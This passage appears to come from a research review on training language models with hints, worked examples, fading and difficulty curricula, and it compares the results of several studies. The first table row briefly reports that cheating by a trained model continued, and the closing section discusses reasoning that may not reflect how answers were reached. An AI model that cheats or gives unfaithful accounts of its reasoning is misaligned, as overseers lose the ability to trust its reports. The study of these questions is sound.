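| CoT Gradient (Jia and colleagues) | Which tokens change the weights | Dependence of the answer on the chain; disclosure of hints and cheating | More dependence and disclosure; no loss of accuracy in competition mathematics; cheating continued |
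| CRoS (Yu and colleagues) | Sensitivity to the order of the lines | Correctness of answers and steps; disclosure of hints | Higher accuracy on new puzzles and more disclosure of hints |
| Latent steps with a decoder (Chen and colleagues) | Hidden steps | Whether a probe could recover the written steps | 39.1% accuracy, compared with 18.3% from answers only and 43.1% with written steps |
| Less noise in the steps (Wang and colleagues) | Quality of the process data | Whether changing a step changes the answer | Faithful steps below a noise threshold, skipped steps above it |

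## Do fading and ordered curricula work for models as they do for students?

The research on fading suggests training a model by supplying most of a solution at first, then less as the model improves. Several groups have tried this, some citing the education research. How well it should work depends on why fading helps students, because some of the reasons don't apply to models.

### Where the analogy has a mechanism behind it

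Worked examples are supposed to help novices by sparing their working memory. A transformer has no comparable limit while it trains. It uses roughly the same computation on every token, so a redundant step doesn't reduce the computation available for the next one. It does face a limit when it has to answer immediately, because a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation before the answer begins. Writing out steps gets around that limit, as working on paper does for a student, but this helps the model produce an answer rather than learn from an example.

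Self-explanation also carries over poorly, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model only to predict the next token, not to explain why a step is valid. Arif's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *From Classroom to Context Window*, likewise finds that this kind of training has no counterpart to the schemas students build in memory.

Two other explanations apply better to models. One is lost practice, which could harm a model as well as a student. The other is that a learner must sometimes succeed to improve by trial and error, a requirement that can be stated exactly for a model.

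### Why a problem the model never solves teaches it nothing

In a common form of training with an outcome reward, the model makes a group of attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones score 0.75 above it and become more probable, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less probable. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

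Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group provides a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
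| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 0% |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, derived an upper limit on how much one training step can improve the model. The limit is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy on the problem, so it is highest at 50 percent accuracy. Learning isn't necessarily fastest there, and the chance of a useful group is already 94 percent when the model succeeds 30 percent of the time. The exact target probably matters less than avoiding problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

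More training may not be enough when a model almost never gets a problem right. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 200 extra training steps on eight kinds of physics problem that it had failed to learn. The model still learned none of them, and for seven of the eight, it got no right answers in about 8,500 attempts at each kind.

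### Giving the model the start of a solution

Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right 1 percent of the time. It needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get the whole solution right. With the first half in the prompt, it needs about 100. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *QuestA*, but in their simplified setting, a success with the hint directly makes the same solution more likely without it. In a real model, the hint is part of the prompt, so only a test without hints can show whether the skill carries over.

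That test used Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned well. Another small model had solved each training problem at most once in eight attempts. For the first 100 training steps, the prompt included the first half of a written solution, and for the next 1,900 it included the first quarter. This resembles backward fading, since the end of the solution disappears first. The test problems came without hints.

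| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| Outcome reward, no hints | 60.4% |
| Outcome reward, half of the solution throughout | 60.3% |
| Outcome reward, half of the solution and then a quarter | 63.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems produced more than seven points of the ten-point gain, and the hints added 2.8. The model trained with hints also learned faster, taking 1,100 steps to pass the final score that the model trained without them reached after 2,000. Before training, the model failed all 32 attempts on 11 of 60 problems from two years of the AIME competition, and training with hints reduced that number to 5.

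The run with fading did better in the table than the run with constant help, but the two runs also used different problems. QuestA keeps only problems that the model gets wrong at least half the time even with the hint. By the paper's counts before training, that left about 1,900 problems when the hint was half of the solution and about 10,700 when it was a quarter. The run with constant help may have done worse because it had fewer problems to learn from.

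A quarter of the solution also helped little. The model failed all eight attempts at 3,812 of the problems without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution, and only 143 with half. The second stage was therefore close to unaided practice, which may be why removing the last quarter brought no further gain.

SEELE, the method in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, sets the length of the hint separately for each problem. The model makes 32 attempts in four rounds. After each round, the method fits a curve to the results so far and uses it to choose the hint that should bring the success rate to 50 percent. The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how hard their questions are:

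success rate = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(h + μ))).

Here h is the share of the solution in the hint, b is the lowest success rate, k sets how sharply success rises with h, and μ is higher for a more able model. If b is 0, k is 10 and μ is −0.4, the model succeeds 12 percent of the time with a fifth of the solution, 50 percent with two fifths and 88 percent with three fifths. The next hint would therefore contain two fifths of the solution.

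| Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5% | 42.0% |
| Imitating the solutions | 25.8% | 50.4% |
| Outcome reward, no hints | 24.2% | 55.7% |
| SEELE | 34.2% | 59.0% |

The comparison with outcome reward alone gives SEELE an advantage, because the researchers trained on problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed. A smaller model would rarely have earned a reward on these without help. Adjusting the hint to each problem accounts for only part of the gain. The same small model scored between 31.5 and 31.7 percent with three longer fixed hints and 32.1 percent with hints of random length. With the shortest fixed hint it scored 24.0 percent, no better than with no hint.

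### Advice that follows the model's mistakes

Partial solutions have to be cut from a written solution, but AutoScaffold can also give general advice. Every ten training steps, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, reads the student model's recent attempts and writes a strategy for each class of task that needs one. On simulated household chores, for example, the student often put the first of two objects in place and then picked it up again, so GPT-5.5 wrote advice on finding and placing the second.

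Before using new advice, the system tests the student on held-out tasks with the new advice, with the old advice and with none. It then includes the advice in at most half of the groups of attempts, so the student keeps practising alone. GPT-5.5 is instructed to start withdrawing support once the student succeeds without it more than half the time.

In tests without advice, the student completed 93.9 percent of the household tasks, compared with 86.7 percent after reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on questions that require searching for information rose from 42.1 to 46.1 percent. In mathematics, where the system also used partial solutions, scores rose less, from 68.7 to 70.1 percent for one model and from 60.4 to 62.4 percent for Nemotron-1.5B.

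Zhang and colleagues present the Nemotron result as better than QuestA's, with a third of the training. This holds against QuestA's score of 61.1 percent after 1,100 steps, but QuestA reached 63.3 percent after 2,000. The help in the Nemotron run also hardly faded. The average hint grew from 28.7 to 33.7 percent of the solution over the first 100 steps, then shrank to 26.7 percent by the end.

### How a model comes to depend on help

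A model trained with hints in its prompts may not learn to do the same tasks without them. Mendes and colleagues suspected this dependence when hints on a small set of very hard problems lowered their model's scores when it was given many attempts. Zhang and colleagues varied the help on the household tasks, then tested every version of the model without help.

| Help during training | Tasks completed without help |
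|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Updated advice, shown at most half the time | 93.9% |
| Updated advice, always shown | 86.0% |
| Updated advice, not tested before use | 79.8% |
| Fixed advice from an earlier project | 78.6% |

Showing the advice every time removed the whole benefit. This fits the idea that constant help harms learning by reducing practice rather than by overloading working memory, which a transformer doesn't have. The result for fixed advice is harder to interpret, because the advice was written for another project and may not have suited this student even at the start.

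In an extreme case from the Leiden thesis, Arif fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small language model, to correct grammar in 19,892 sentences by learners of English. Arif trained one version on each faulty sentence and its correction, and the other with an explanation between the two. For "It's difficult answer at the question", the explanation was that the correction adds "to" to fix the verb form and removes the unnecessary "at".

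The score combines the share of a model's changes that were right with the share of errors it corrected, giving more weight to the first. Plain training scored 31.3 out of 100. The version trained with explanations scored 64.2 when the test included them but only 11.7 when it didn't. Without explanations in the test, this version mostly copied the sentence unchanged. It corrected only 3 percent of the errors, compared with 23 percent for the plain version, though its changes were right about as often (32 percent compared with 35 percent). The results were similar in all ten repetitions.

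Arif meant to test the worked-example effect, but the format was closer to a hint that gives away the answer. The explanation named the words to change, and the training loss covered only the correction, so the model never learned to write explanations itself. A student is also supposed to apply a worked example's method to the next problem, whereas this model could do well by following instructions that came with every question. The experiment is good evidence that one small model depended on help in one task, but weak evidence about worked examples.

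QuestA's model also trained with hints it never had to write, yet it got better at solving problems without them. It still had to complete each solution, and it could solve many problems unaided from the start. For most of its training, the hints were too short to change the task much.

### A randomised test of worked examples

The physics study by Ran and colleagues tested worked examples more directly. It uses formulas that hold only under certain conditions. For a small rise in carbon dioxide, for instance, the extra heating of the planet is nearly proportional to the rise, but for a large one it grows more slowly. If C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one, the heating in watts per square metre is

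- 5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀ for small rises
- 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) for small or large rises.

For a rise of 1 percent, both formulas give about 0.05. For a doubling, the first gives 5.35 and the second gives the correct 3.71.

The researchers collected 72 such cases, which they call mechanisms, and wrote matching problems inside and outside the range where the familiar formula works. In 16 tests of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower outside that range. Leading models that could reason before answering got 97 to 99 percent right on a related set of problems, so the difficulty mainly affects smaller models and models that answer without reasoning.

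Reinforcement learning helped Qwen3-8B mostly on mechanisms where the model already had some success. The model learned all ten mechanisms on which more than 10 percent of its early attempts were correct. On 14 others, it had produced no correct answers in 1,280 attempts each, and it did not learn 13 of these in any run that started without examples.

For the randomised experiment, the researchers chose 17 mechanisms that the model rarely solved and had failed to learn by reinforcement learning alone. They ran the training twice, with a different random seed each time, and in each run they randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples. This gave 34 observations, one per mechanism in each run.

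To make an example, they gave the model the right formula, had it write a program to solve the problem, and ran the program to check it. They then removed the formula from the question, much as STaR removes its hints. Each example paired a problem outside the familiar range with a matching problem inside it. They briefly trained the model to reproduce these programs and other verified solutions of its own. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same regardless of the number of examples.

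At the end, accuracy outside the familiar range was 61.3 percentage points higher for mechanisms with examples than for those without. The model got at least half of the problems right in 16 of the 26 observations with examples and in none of the 8 without. Six mechanisms had examples in only one of the two repetitions. For four of these, the model solved almost every problem in the repetition with examples and none in the one without, and no mechanism showed the reverse.

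The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 38.5 to 82.9 points. To calculate it, the researchers drew 17 mechanisms at random from the original 17, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results. The interval is wide because there were few mechanisms and the model tended to learn each one almost completely or not at all. The researchers also reshuffled which mechanisms had received examples, and a difference this large came up only 0.2 percent of the time, so the benefit is very unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain.

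Most of the improvement came after the examples, during reinforcement learning. With one example, accuracy was 3.3 percent after fine-tuning and 55.0 percent after reinforcement learning. With four, it rose from 50.6 to 87.5 percent. This is expected, because even a 2 percent success rate gives a group of eight attempts a 15 percent chance of containing a right answer, which reinforcement learning can build on. When the researchers pooled this experiment with a second one, they found that the model eventually learned all 22 mechanisms that it solved at least 2 percent of the time after fine-tuning. However, they chose that threshold after seeing the data.

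The content of the examples also mattered. When the researchers replaced the programs with a one-sentence statement of the formula, the gain was only 6.5 points, with an interval from −9.0 to 20.0. After training on the sentence, the model never reproduced it when asked and rarely used it in its solutions.

The second experiment, on Ministral 3 8B, found a difference of 50.0 points, but its interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4, so it does not confirm the first. Only three of its 12 mechanisms served as controls without examples, and the model learned one of those anyway. It is also unclear how far the learning spreads, because the test problems had new numbers but the same structure as the examples. On 46 separately written problems, models trained with examples scored 19.0 percent and those trained without them scored 15.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Those problems were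 a poor test of transfer because they did not match the mechanisms that had received examples.

The experiment's results fit the prediction that worked steps help most when a learner can't yet do a kind of task. It did not test fading, because the examples stopped all at once when reinforcement learning began.

### Harder problems instead of less help

A developer can also keep training challenging by changing the problems. *QuestA* trained copies of Nemotron-1.5B on about 4,000 problems each, either ones the model nearly always solved or ones it nearly always failed. After training on the easy problems, the model could solve a smaller share of test problems, given many attempts at each, than before training. Training on the hard problems raised that share, but slowly.

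In *STRETCH the Boundaries*, Yu, Lee and Feng (2026) have one model both write problems and solve them. The model gets the highest reward for writing problems it solves half the time, so the problems should get harder as it improves. On one set of planning problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 63.6 percent right after this training, compared with 61.7 and 60.1 percent after two other methods that train a model on its own problems. On a second set, it got 55.0 percent right, compared with 53.2 and 54.1 percent.

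These margins are small, and the methods differ in ways other than how they set the difficulty. Neither study trained a model on the same problems in different orders, so they provide little evidence on whether going from easy to hard matters in itself.

### Cutting the middle out of long reasoning

If redundant steps can hurt knowledgeable students, long reasoning traces might contain too much for a capable model. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on stronger models' reasoning traces with different parts removed. One version kept the beginning and end of each trace and dropped about a fifth of the text from the middle, where traces often repeat checks or backtrack.

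| Average accuracy on three tests | Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 traces | Qwen3-8B, 100,000 traces | Qwen3-4B, 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 73.5% | 65.8% | 59.0% |
| Beginning only | 73.7% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| End only | 71.8% | 59.9% | 52.7% |
| Both ends | 75.2% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Keeping both ends worked at least as well as keeping everything, but the gains were small. For the largest model, nearly all of the improvement came from one competition with 30 problems, where it solved the equivalent of 1.3 more problems.

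How the text is shortened also matters. The largest model's score fell to 70.9 percent when the traces kept a random selection of steps instead, and to 60.1 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 condensed them in a way that was meant to keep the essential reasoning. A model can apparently do without a block of exploration in the middle, but a tidy summary of the whole search makes much poorer training data, which agrees with the earlier evidence on polished solutions.

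### Expertise reversal or its opposite?

The physics experiment fits the half of expertise reversal that says guidance helps novices, since the examples helped the model solve mechanisms it could hardly solve before. SEELE also improved on outcome reward alone by 10.0 points for the weaker model and 3.3 for the stronger one, although the stronger model also had special training in mathematics.

There is less evidence that guidance holds back more capable models. In the closest case, the mid-training study by Tan and colleagues, imitating thoughts inserted by a large model helped Llama-3-8B but hurt Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics. Trimming traces also helped larger models slightly more than smaller ones. On the same 1,000 traces, it added 1.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one, though differences this small could be noise.

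In other studies, however, the weaker learner benefited less from guidance. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a stronger model's improvements to the training solutions could hurt small models. The expanded expert solutions of Mendes and colleagues helped a Llama model that could already reason but not a weaker one.

These findings may not conflict with expertise reversal, because a longer or better solution may not always give a weaker learner more guidance. A strong model's trace can be long and still rely on steps that a small model can't carry out, or use wording that is hard for the small model to predict. Similarly, novices in one study that van Gog and Rummel reviewed did better with instructions from somewhat advanced people than with instructions from experts. The weak models may have needed more basic help rather than less help. None of these studies gave weak and strong models the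 same steps while also varying the number of steps, so none fully tests expertise reversal.

### What the studies measured

Nearly all of this evidence concerns performance. The studies of QuestA, SEELE, AutoScaffold and STRETCH, and the Leiden thesis, did not test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answers. This gap is especially serious for hints, because a model that practises while shown part of the solution may learn to steer its reasoning towards results it has been given.

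Hwang and colleagues came somewhat closer. They removed parts of existing traces and had a model answer again, and the answer changed least when they removed the middle. But that model had not been trained on the traces. For the trained models, they had another model judge whether the reasoning was smooth and free of repetition, but reasoning can be both without being faithful.

Ran and colleagues tested whether a model's stated judgment about a formula matches its use of that formula. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge, alongside each problem, whether the familiar formula applied. Outside the familiar range, 52 percent of its wrong answers matched the formula's result when it had judged the formula valid, and 53 percent when it had judged the formula invalid, so the judgment made no visible difference to these mistakes.

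Training didn't close this gap. On the mechanisms Qwen3-8B learned from an outcome reward, its answers improved, but it became 9.5 points worse at telling when the familiar formula applied. Training with worked examples produced no clear change in this ability. The model may have learned to use the more general formula everywhere, as one could with the logarithm for carbon dioxide. It could then get the right answer without recognising that the simpler formula had failed.
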